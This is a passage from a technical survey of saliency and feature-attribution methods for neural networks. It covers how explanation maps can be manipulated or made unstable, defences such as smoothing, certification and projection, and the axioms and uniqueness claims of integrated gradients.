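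*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that when a model's output jumps under arbitrarily small changes to the input, any explanation that follows the output must also be unstable. The proof supports blaming the model for unstable explanations in such cases, but it does not settle the dispute, because the attacks on maps leave the output almost unchanged.

The two positions lead to different advice for a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy. If the model is at fault, the unstable map is a useful warning that the network's sensitivity to particular pixels is unstable. A more stable map would hide this, so the remedy is a better network. If the method is at fault, the network may have good grounds for its decision, and the doctor needs a map that ignores fluctuations too small to matter.

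The ripple function supports both positions. Its gradient is correct at every point, so the map measures the slope faithfully. But x₂ can never change the output by more than 0.004, so a map that ranks x₂ first does not explain why the output is close to 1. The mistake is to treat the slope at one point as the reason for a decision. The defence that the map is correct also applies only to methods meant to measure the slope, which excludes guided backpropagation.

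*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up on defences, considers credit decisions where the law requires an explanation. An applicant could alter the input to make it look as though the lender relied on a forbidden characteristic. A lender could alter the model to hide that it did. Neither the lender nor a court could rely on such a map as evidence, even if it showed the gradient correctly.

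### Smoothing the explanation

The easiest defence is to smooth the map without changing the network that makes the prediction. In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a softplus only while computing the map, and found that a softplus parameter β of around 1 worked well. As they lowered β for manipulated images, the original maps reappeared. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly, but in their tests the resulting maps matched the attacker's target much less closely.

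SmoothGrad had a similar effect. For a network with a single ReLU, averaging the gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise provably gives the exact gradient of a softplus. In deeper networks, the two methods' maps are only similar. The softplus method needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50 copies.

On the ripple function, SmoothGrad with noise of standard deviation 0.003 shrinks the second entry of the gradient to at most 0.02, so the map is nearly (1, 0) at both points. Averaging cancels the ripple's upward and downward slopes, but it would not smooth out a bend much wider than the noise.

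When a network's ReLUs are replaced with a smoother function to compute the map, the map no longer describes the network that made the prediction. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, trained a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and then made this replacement. Accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. The size of the drop depends on the network and on β, but anyone who uses a smoothed copy should at least check that it still makes the same prediction.

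### Training a steadier network

The 2020 follow-up changed the network instead. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that a map can change by at most the Hessian's largest size times the length of the path between the two images. They reduced the Hessian in three ways. Weight decay keeps the weights small, training with softplus limits the curvature of each unit to β/4, and a training penalty reduces the Hessian directly. Computing the Hessian exactly would take one backward pass per input value, so they estimated its size with random vectors. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) used the exact Hessian on only three small tabular datasets because computing it was slow.

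With all three measures together, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 images changed the maps much less. The average correlation between the maps before and after the noise rose from 0.32 to 0.73 for the gradient and from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients. Accuracy fell slightly at moderate settings and a lot at strong ones. These figures measure robustness to random noise, and a deliberate attack would be a harder test.

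Even in the ordinary network, the correlation was 0.78 for guided backpropagation and 0.91 for LRP with the z⁺ rule. Maps from these methods hardly respond to the later layers, so a map can be stable without being faithful. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) likewise warns that a very stable map may point to a misleading region.

Adversarial training is a broader remedy, developed to protect predictions. At each step it finds a small change to the training image that makes the network do worse, then trains the network on the altered image. Several groups noticed that the resulting networks' gradients look more sensible to people. Noack, Ahern and colleagues tested the converse in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained networks to match such gradients, and the networks'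 predictions became harder to attack. These target gradients came from an adversarially trained network, so the new networks may have copied some of its robustness. But targets made with SmoothGrad worked better still, which suggests that copying doesn't fully explain the result.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) found in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on Imagenette. The maps became sparser and changed less under random noise, but they changed more relative to the change in the network's output. Bhusal and colleagues treat this as a loss of stability, though it could also happen because adversarial training steadies the output even more than the map.

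To try to remedy this, they blurred the activations of an early layer during adversarial training. On Fashion MNIST, this recovered much of the lost stability relative to the output. On CIFAR-10, the score for the gradient barely changed, from 2.55 to 2.54, compared with 2.33 for ordinary training. They also showed the maps to 65 graduate students, who rated their trust in the classification at 2.02 out of 5 with maps from ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring added. These ratings measure how plausible the maps seemed to the students and don't show whether the maps are faithful to the network.

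Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several defences against a deliberate attack on the gradient of the log-probability. Their sensitivity score is roughly the distance between the maps before and after the attack, with each map scaled to length 1, so 0 means no change in direction and 2 means a complete reversal. They tested a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, both trained from scratch on Imagenette.

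| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on large input gradients | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
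| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The ResNet-50 with chance-level accuracy has the most stable map in the table. Among the useful networks, the gradient penalty gave the best accuracy but made training about four times slower. A large learning rate did almost as well without slowing training. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that large training steps lead to networks whose loss is flatter with respect to the weights, and that under certain assumptions this makes the output less curved with respect to the image. Maps made from a transformer's attention weights, which record how much each patch draws on the others, often did not benefit. Mehrpanah and colleagues have not yet tested the method on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

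### Guarantees against small changes

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a better one, so some researchers prove limits on what any attack can do. Earlier certificates gave one number for the whole image, such as a minimum overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They make 100 copies of an image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, compute a map for each copy, and record whether each pixel is in the top K%. A pixel gets a certificate if the evidence shows, with high confidence, that it falls on the same side of the cut-off with a probability above τ. Its status is then guaranteed for any change to the image shorter than

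R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10

where Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point below which a share τ of a standard normal distribution lies, here with τ = 0.75. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the original map.

They tested 12 methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images. At the input layer, almost no pixels in the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients maps were certified. RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, had the best results, followed by LRP. When they computed the maps at the last spatial layer, the gradient and guided backpropagation had some of the highest shares of certified pixels on ResNet-18. But those maps were nearly constant grid patterns, and they located the right picture in a 2 × 2 grid no better than chance.

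The guaranteed radius of 0.10 is also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack by Ghorbani and colleagues could change each of 150,528 values by 8/255, which allows a total change of length up to about 12. This is about 120 times the radius, so the guarantee does not cover an attack of that size.

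## Do a model's predictions determine its gradient map?

Two networks can give every class the same probability on every possible image and still have completely different gradient maps. A map usually explains a single logit, but the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered a network that adds the same function of the image, g(x), to all its logits. With two classes, the probability of the first is then

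exp(S₁ + g) / (exp(S₁ + g) + exp(S₂ + g)) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂))

because the factor exp(g) cancels. The gradient of each logit, however, changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, so can the change to the map.

For example, a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ might compute a husky logit of 2x₁ and a wolf logit of x₂. The table shows the effect at (1, 1) of adding the same term to both logits.

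| | Original | 5x₂ added to both | 2x₁ subtracted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit | 2x₁ | 2x₁ + 5x₂ | 0 |
| Wolf logit | x₂ | 6x₂ | x₂ − 2x₁ |
| Probability of husky | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the husky logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient of husky minus wolf | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient of the husky probability | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) | (0.39, −0.20) |

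In the second network, x₂ gets the highest score for "husky", although raising x₂ lowers the predicted probability of "husky". The third network's husky map is blank. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad change in the same way if they are applied to a single logit. The integrated gradients scores still add up to the change in the logit, but the logit now includes g.

The last two rows stay the same because g drops out of any difference between logits. It also drops out of the gradient of a probability:

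∇pᵢ = pᵢ · (∇Sᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇Sⱼ)

Adding ∇g to every ∇S changes nothing here, since the probabilities sum to 1. Both alternatives have drawbacks. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit because a class's probability can rise when only the scores of other classes fall. The gradient of a probability also nearly vanishes when the network is almost certain. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that the gradient of the training loss has a similar problem, and that random effects of training can then dominate it. A logit difference doesn't shrink like this, but the analyst has to choose a second class. The map for "husky rather than wolf" will differ from the one for "husky rather than sofa", which is reasonable because these are different questions.

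Even these gradients are fixed only if the two networks' probabilities match exactly everywhere. Srinivas and Fleuret show that two networks with nearly equal losses can have very different gradients if one loss has a fine ripple, like the one in x₁ − 0.002 cos(1000x₂). Matching only the predicted labels fixes almost nothing about the gradient. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that for any two-class model, there is another that predicts the same label everywhere and, except close to the boundary between the classes, has the gradient of almost any chosen function.

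### Why ordinary maps have any structure

If training constrains the logits' gradients so little, ordinary maps could have been pure noise, yet their bright pixels cluster around the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits accidentally model what images in each class look like. If exp(Sᵢ(x)) is proportional to how common image x is within class i, and the classes are equally frequent, then the softmax is Bayes' rule for the probability of a class given an image. The gradient of the husky logit would then point towards more typical pictures of huskies. It could highlight fur, which is typical of huskies but does little to distinguish them from wolves.

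They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks to make the implicit image model either more or less accurate. To check the effect, they synthesised images by following each network's gradients and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class. It did so for 59% of the images from an ordinary network, 73% after training to improve the image model and 16% after training to worsen it. The gradient maps became cleaner when the image model improved and noisier when it worsened.

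These results support the hypothesis, but a plain penalty on large gradients gave the best score, 80%, without explicitly training an image model. Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. They also found that maps from the penalised network and from the one with the better image model identified the ordinary network's least important pixels more accurately than its own map did. They count these maps as better explanations of the ordinary network. But a map computed from another network cannot show what is specific to the ordinary one, so maps may score well on this test mostly by locating the object. Srinivas and Fleuret advise avoiding logit gradients, or at least using them only on networks trained in one of these two ways.

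### Directions that the data never test

A random array of pixel values almost always looks like static. Researchers therefore often assume that realistic images lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, that has far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. Training fits the network's predictions on this surface but does little to constrain how they change when an image moves off it.

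Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that this leaves most of the gradient undetermined. For any classifier and any target map, there is a second classifier with the same outputs everywhere on the surface and a map close to the target. The mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the surface and D is the dimension of the input, provided the maps are scaled so that no two entries differ by more than 1. Fashion MNIST images have 784 pixels, and the paper approximated their surface with 30 dimensions, so the bound is about 0.04. The proof shows only that such a classifier exists, so experiments are needed to test whether training can find it.

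They illustrate the result with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income:

score = 0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income

A logistic function turns the score into a probability. The gradient, (0.9, 0.1), exposes the discrimination. Now suppose that the model also receives the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times their income. For every real applicant, 0.4 · income − tax is zero, so adding 1,000 times this quantity changes no decision:

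new score = 0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1,000 · tax

A man with an income of 0.5, on a scale where the highest income is 1, pays 0.2 in tax and scores 0.95 under both formulas. But the gradient of the new formula is (0.9, 400.1, −1,000), and on a bar chart the gender value would be too small to see. An attentive auditor might notice two huge values whose effects cancel out, but in an image classifier the change can be spread over thousands of pixels.

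Anders and colleagues then trained image classifiers to match the outputs of an ordinary network while their saliency maps showed the number 42. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 with the target, and a single network could produce the 42 for the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The paper reports an accuracy change of about 0.2%, which fits its results on MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Its CIFAR-10 results show larger but still small losses of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points.

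### Projecting the map onto the data

To fix this, Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Two models that agree everywhere on the surface also have the same slopes along it, so their maps are identical after this projection. In the loan example, the direction off the surface is (0, 0.4, −1). Removing the component along it from either gradient gives (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender again has by far the highest score. Income and tax share the small remaining effect because they always rise together.

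For images, the surface has to be estimated. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image's nearest neighbours in the training set. The images in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so the researchers used autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and rebuild it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. The projected maps of the original and manipulated networks looked alike. When the researchers trained networks to falsify the projected maps, those maps changed much less than ordinary ones had. They describe estimating the surface for ImageNet as resource-intensive and challenging.

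Projection does not solve the problem that Srinivas and Fleuret identified. Adding the same function g to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, but g can vary along the surface as well as off it, so it can still change the projected map of a single logit. An analyst would need to project the gradient of a probability or a logit difference instead.

The projected maps were also less noisy. Anders and colleagues' explanation is that training doesn't determine the slopes off the surface, so they are essentially random. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) supports this with measurements on CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks responded more strongly to random changes off the estimated surface than to equally large changes along it. As the penalty on large gradients increased, the response off the surface fell first, while the response along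 it stayed about the same. The network needs the slopes along the surface to tell classes apart, but it can lose the others without classifying less accurately. This may also explain why the gradient penalty did so well in the CIFAR-100 experiment. When the penalty was too strong, the useful slopes shrank too and accuracy dropped steeply.

### Altering large classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) had already shown in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that such changes were feasible in large networks. They fine-tuned three standard ImageNet classifiers so that the models' maps changed but their accuracy largely did not. The changes carried over to validation images that the researchers had not used in training, whereas perturbing an image changes only that image's map.

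Heo and colleagues attacked Grad-CAM and a version of LRP, aiming to move the highlight to the edge of the picture, suppress the highest scores or shift the centre of the map. Top-1 accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, and top-5 accuracy by at most 1.6. By thresholds they set themselves, the attack succeeded on more than half of 10,000 images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, method and aim. Making the map for an elephant highlight a fire engine in the same picture, and vice versa, was harder. This worked on about 95% of test images when they targeted LRP on VGG19, but on at most 4% with DenseNet-121. SmoothGrad was also harder to manipulate. In the one network they tried, producing a convincing false map reduced top-5 accuracy by about 10%.

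The new maps would be correct if the altered networks had started to rely on different pixels. Heo and colleagues checked this for one network by removing pixels in the order given by the old map and by the new one. The old map still identified the pixels that mattered to the altered network, while the new map did worse than a random order and so was wrong about that network.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues, but because a map responds to the model's weights, someone who controls the weights can shape the map.

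### What a map is worth in an audit

Heo and colleagues give the example of a developer who discovers that a network for predicting income relies on race and sex. The developer changes the map instead of removing the bias, then submits the network to a regulator. When they demonstrated this on census data, the altered network was essentially as accurate as before, but its LRP map no longer gave high scores to race or sex.

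Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cases like this from cooperative ones, such as debugging, where everyone wants an accurate explanation. A bank that has refused a loan benefits from an explanation the applicant cannot contest. It may be able to get one without tampering with anything, by choosing among many reasonable models, explanation methods and settings. Their examples use tables of personal data and methods such as LIME and SHAP, which alter the input and observe the output, but the same choices exist for gradient maps. LIME and SHAP also test the model on inputs far from realistic data, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a model can be designed to exploit this to hide discrimination.

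Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the loan example, changing an applicant's gender from male to female while keeping income and tax the same lowers the probability of a loan from 0.72 to 0.30 under both formulas. The changed applicant is still realistic, so the bank cannot hide this result without changing how it treats real women. Bordt and colleagues caution that it is still unclear which legally relevant properties an examiner can establish through queries alone.

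A reassuring map from an interested party is therefore weak evidence, because an unmanipulated model and a manipulated one could both have produced it. An incriminating map deserves more weight, since the owner had no reason to fabricate it. Computing the map independently from the weights helps the auditor, but this alone would not expose the manipulations described here, which are in the weights themselves. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that no known strategy can completely rule out explanations that make a model look fairer than it is.

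### Networks that nobody has manipulated

In ordinary training, the starting weights and other chance factors determine the free part of the gradient. The map may be noisy or peculiar to one network, but nobody has deliberately steered it towards a misleading picture. A developer can reasonably use it to form a hypothesis and test it, as Selvaraju and colleagues did with their classifier of doctors and nurses.

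Black and colleagues measured how much these accidents affect gradient maps. For each of several datasets, they trained hundreds of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared the networks' gradient maps for the same input. The table shows the results for the non-image datasets. An overlap of 0.27 means two networks shared, on average, 27% of their five highest-scored features.

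| Dataset | Inputs on which some networks disagreed | Top-5 overlap, same input, different networks | Top-5 overlap, different inputs, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Seizure | 6% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income) | 9% | 0.83 | 0.46 |

The German Credit networks had only 800 training examples and often disagreed about the decision, so it is unsurprising that their maps differed. The Seizure networks are a better example, because they nearly always agreed on the prediction but shared few of their top features. On Fashion MNIST, two networks' maps of the same image had a structural similarity of only 0.25, compared with 0.50 for one network's maps of different images. The Adult networks, however, mostly agreed on which features mattered. The extent to which ordinary training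 determines the map therefore depends heavily on the data.

The problem also affects text classifiers. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared classifiers that differed only in their starting weights and gave the same prediction for the vast majority of texts. With integrated gradients, the overlap between the classifiers' highest-scoring 25% of features (intersection divided by union) fell to almost 0.5.

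Two such maps can both be correct, since each describes a different network. It would be a mistake to treat either one as a finding about the task, such as that a certain feature of a brain recording indicates a seizure. Black and colleagues found that averaging the maps of several networks made them more consistent, but an average describes the group and may not fit any one network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead builds language models that must all express their attributions through the same fixed set of concepts. Different training runs still produce different weights, but their attributions at least refer to the same concepts and use the same baseline.

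## What do the axioms of integrated gradients guarantee?

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients because they did not trust experiments to separate good attribution methods from bad ones. A common experiment alters the highest-scored pixels and measures how far the network's output falls. The output may fall sharply only because the network never saw such an image in training, and if it barely falls, the cause may be either the network or the method. They therefore listed properties that a method should have for any network and any data, called them axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

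In the table, F is the output to explain, x the input, x′ the baseline and Aᵢ the score of feature i.

| Axiom | Requirement | Breaks it, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then Aᵢ ≠ 0 | Gradient, deconvnet, guided backpropagation |
| Dummy | If F never depends on feature i, then Aᵢ = 0 | Guided backpropagation |
| Implementation invariance | If F(z) = G(z) for every input z, then F and G get the same scores | DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation |
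| Completeness | Σᵢ Aᵢ = F(x) − F(x′) | Gradient, SmoothGrad |
| Linearity | Aᵢ(aF + bG) = aAᵢ(F) + bAᵢ(G) | Guided backpropagation |
| Symmetry | If swapping features i and j never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ = Aⱼ | Changing one feature at a time, in a fixed order |

The gradient violates sensitivity on the earlier example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), because the function is flat at x = 2. Integrated gradients attributes the function's whole rise to x.

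To compare other methods, Sundararajan and colleagues used two small networks:

F = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

G = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Networks F and G both return 0 when x₁ is below 1, and their formulas agree everywhere else, so they compute the same function. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both networks the scores (1.5, −0.5). DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for F but (2, −1) for G, and layer-wise relevance propagation also gives the two networks different scores. Guided backpropagation gives x₂ a score of 0 in both, although raising x₂ from 0 to 1 with x₁ at 3 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

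DeepLIFT depends on the implementation because it replaces each derivative with a ratio of changes from the reference input. The paper attributes this to such ratios not obeying the chain rule, the rule for multiplying derivatives from layer to layer. Its formula for this is wrong for a single chain of values, where the ratios cancel, but the problem is real when several values feed into one unit. Dependence on the implementation is a defect for someone who wants to know which inputs mattered, but the resulting difference between F and G might be useful to someone studying how a network reaches its answer.

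Implementation invariance guarantees identical maps only for networks with exactly equal outputs on every input. *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, invokes the axiom for networks trained from different random seeds, whose maps had an average correlation of only 0.52. Although all the networks were accurate, they were not necessarily the same function, so the axiom allows their maps to differ. It also allows different maps for two networks with equal probabilities but unequal logits, if the maps are computed for a logit.

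### What the scores add up to

Because of completeness, the scores are in the same units as the network's output. A score of 0.2 means that the method attributes to the feature 0.2 units of the change in output between the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues computed these scores for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction and all other pairs −3%. Software approximates the integral with a sum of gradients, and comparing the total score with the change in output checks that approximation. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the two within 5% of each other, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger.

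They describe completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that this is true of integrated gradients but not of methods in general. A rule that always credited the last feature with the whole difference in output would be complete, but would give the first feature nothing even if only the first feature had changed. Integrated gradients avoids this because the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every unchanged feature.

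The original proof of completeness also needed repair, because it assumed only that the network's function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, cite Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This continuous function climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0, not 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) do not exist anywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

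In some networks, a single gradient is enough to compute integrated gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, removed the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its weighted sums. Doubling the input of such a ReLU network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same along the line from zero to the input. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline then equals gradient times input. The flattening in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) cannot occur in such a network, because it depends on the two constants.

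### How the path divides the total

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, f = x₁x₂ rises from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). On the straight path, the two inputs rise together and each gets a score of ½. If x₁ rises to 1 first, it gets 0, because f stays at 0 while x₂ is 0. Then x₂ rises and gets 1. Reversing the order swaps the scores.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate this by drawing the path in a unit square with x₁ on the horizontal axis. The score of x₁ is the area under the path, and the score of x₂ is the area above it. The areas add up to 1 for every path that only moves up or to the right, and a suitable path can produce any split.

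A path method integrates the gradient along any chosen path from baseline to input. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is the basis of SHAP, averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could change one at a time. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give (½, ½) for x₁x₂, but they often disagree. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path, while the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

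In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use a more lopsided example, x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline. At (2, 2), integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to their exponents. The Shapley value assigns half to each input. They find the integrated gradients split fairer because x₁ enters the product a hundred times. But equal shares make more sense for someone interested in the effect of setting an input to zero, since zeroing either one removes the entire output.

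The path can even depend on the network. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the model to reduce noise, and argues that the method still preserves symmetry. However, the method loses linearity, because two networks and their sum may each have a different path.

### Cost sharing and the claim of uniqueness

Economists had already studied how to divide the cost of a joint project among people who make different demands on it. If F is the cost of meeting the demands x, integrated gradients with a zero baseline is a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues used Eric Friedman's theorem from this literature to claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They also claimed to prove that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Both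 claims are false as stated.

Friedman's theorem assumes that higher demands never lower the cost and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input rises, so its scores must be allowed to be negative. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that allowing negative scores admits methods that the theorem excludes. For x₁x₂, for example, a path could circle the unit square once, along the bottom, up the right side, back along the top and down the left side, and then go straight to (1, 1). This gives x₁ a score of −½ and x₂ a score of 1½. The scores add up to 1, and the method satisfies the other three axioms too. But x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. This cannot happen on a path where each input moves in only one direction.

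To exclude such paths, they added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no score may be negative if moving any input from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers F. The remaining methods are exactly the averages over paths without backtracking. The Shapley value is one of these averages, so integrated gradients is still not unique.

Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry theorem. Symmetry restricts the path only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. For any other pair of features, the path may curve. Their counterexample is a bent path that they see no reason to use in practice. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by also requiring that scores stay the same when an input changes units, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then have the same shape for every baseline and input, and symmetry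 makes that shape a straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also proved integrated gradients unique under several other sets of axioms. One set includes proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its input when F depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. This is fair if the inputs are dollars that several people put into the same investment, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede it seems less natural for machine learning.

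Such a theorem is a reason to use integrated gradients only if one accepts its axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that there is a single best method. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. This fits the dispute over min(x₁, x₂), since no fact about the function settles it. But a user who wants to predict something specific about the network can check the scores against what the network does.

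### Equal scores, opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a user can predict from the attribution scores alone how a small change in one feature affects the model's output. An applicant who wants a better credit score needs to know this, as does a hospital checking whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

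Their main theorem covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linearity has a narrower meaning here than in the table. It means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature must get the score that its own function would get alone. By completeness, that score is the change in the function from the baseline to the input.

Two models show what follows from this:

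p = x₁ + x₂

q = min(3x₁, 2 − x₁) + x₂

At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs are 2, and every complete and linear method gives both models the scores (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 under q because the slope of q in x₁ is 3 on the first half of the path and −1 on the second, which averages to 1. But raising x₁ by 0.1 raises p by 0.1 and lowers q by 0.1, so an applicant who took the positive score as advice to raise x₁ would do worse under q. The gradient distinguishes the models, since it is (1, 1) for p and (−1, 1) for q.

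A feature can also get a score of zero when changing it would change the output. The function 2 · min(x₁, 1 − x₁) is 0 at both the baseline x₁ = 0 and the input x₁ = 1, so x₁ gets a score of 0, even though the slope at the input is −2.

The general proof likewise starts with any behaviour of the function within a distance δ of the feature's present value, then changes the function outside that interval until it produces the desired score. The proof assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the interval and that the class of possible models includes the changed functions, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does.

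Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the scores whether a model behaves in one way or another, such as rising or falling. Let s₀ be the rule's lowest probability of a correct answer over all models that behave the first way, and s₁ the lowest over all models that behave the second way. The theorem states that

s₀ + s₁ ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves ½ + ½ without using the model, and in this sense complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing in the worst case. This does not show that the scores are useless for the networks people actually train. The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores. It does not show that reasonable axioms contradict each other, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* suggests this in its summary of the result. Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms.

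Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case. The first is a calculation for the models axⁿ − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of these models if the average of Xⁿ is between ½ and 1, where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. Their proof omits the average of X, so it works only for baselines that average zero. A single baseline of 0.8 with n = 2 meets the stated condition, but the signs differ for only about 2% of the models.

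The second kind of evidence is experimental and more persuasive. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to guessing in almost every case, both at predicting whether raising a feature would help and at finding the features that the output was most sensitive to. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Completeness cannot fully explain the failures on images, because the gradient is not complete and also failed.

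The theorem does not cover some tasks. In a linear model, the scores determine every slope. In any model, the gradient is by definition reliable for a small enough change to the input. The theorem applies only partly to networks without bias terms, because they cannot represent the bent functions. With a zero baseline, their integrated gradients scores equal xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, so dividing a score by a nonzero input gives the slope.

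For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the features and running the model again. Testing whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output would take about 20,000 runs to detect a 1% effect with over 90% probability, if the output cannot change faster than the input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is practical only for narrow questions.

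### A difference from the baseline

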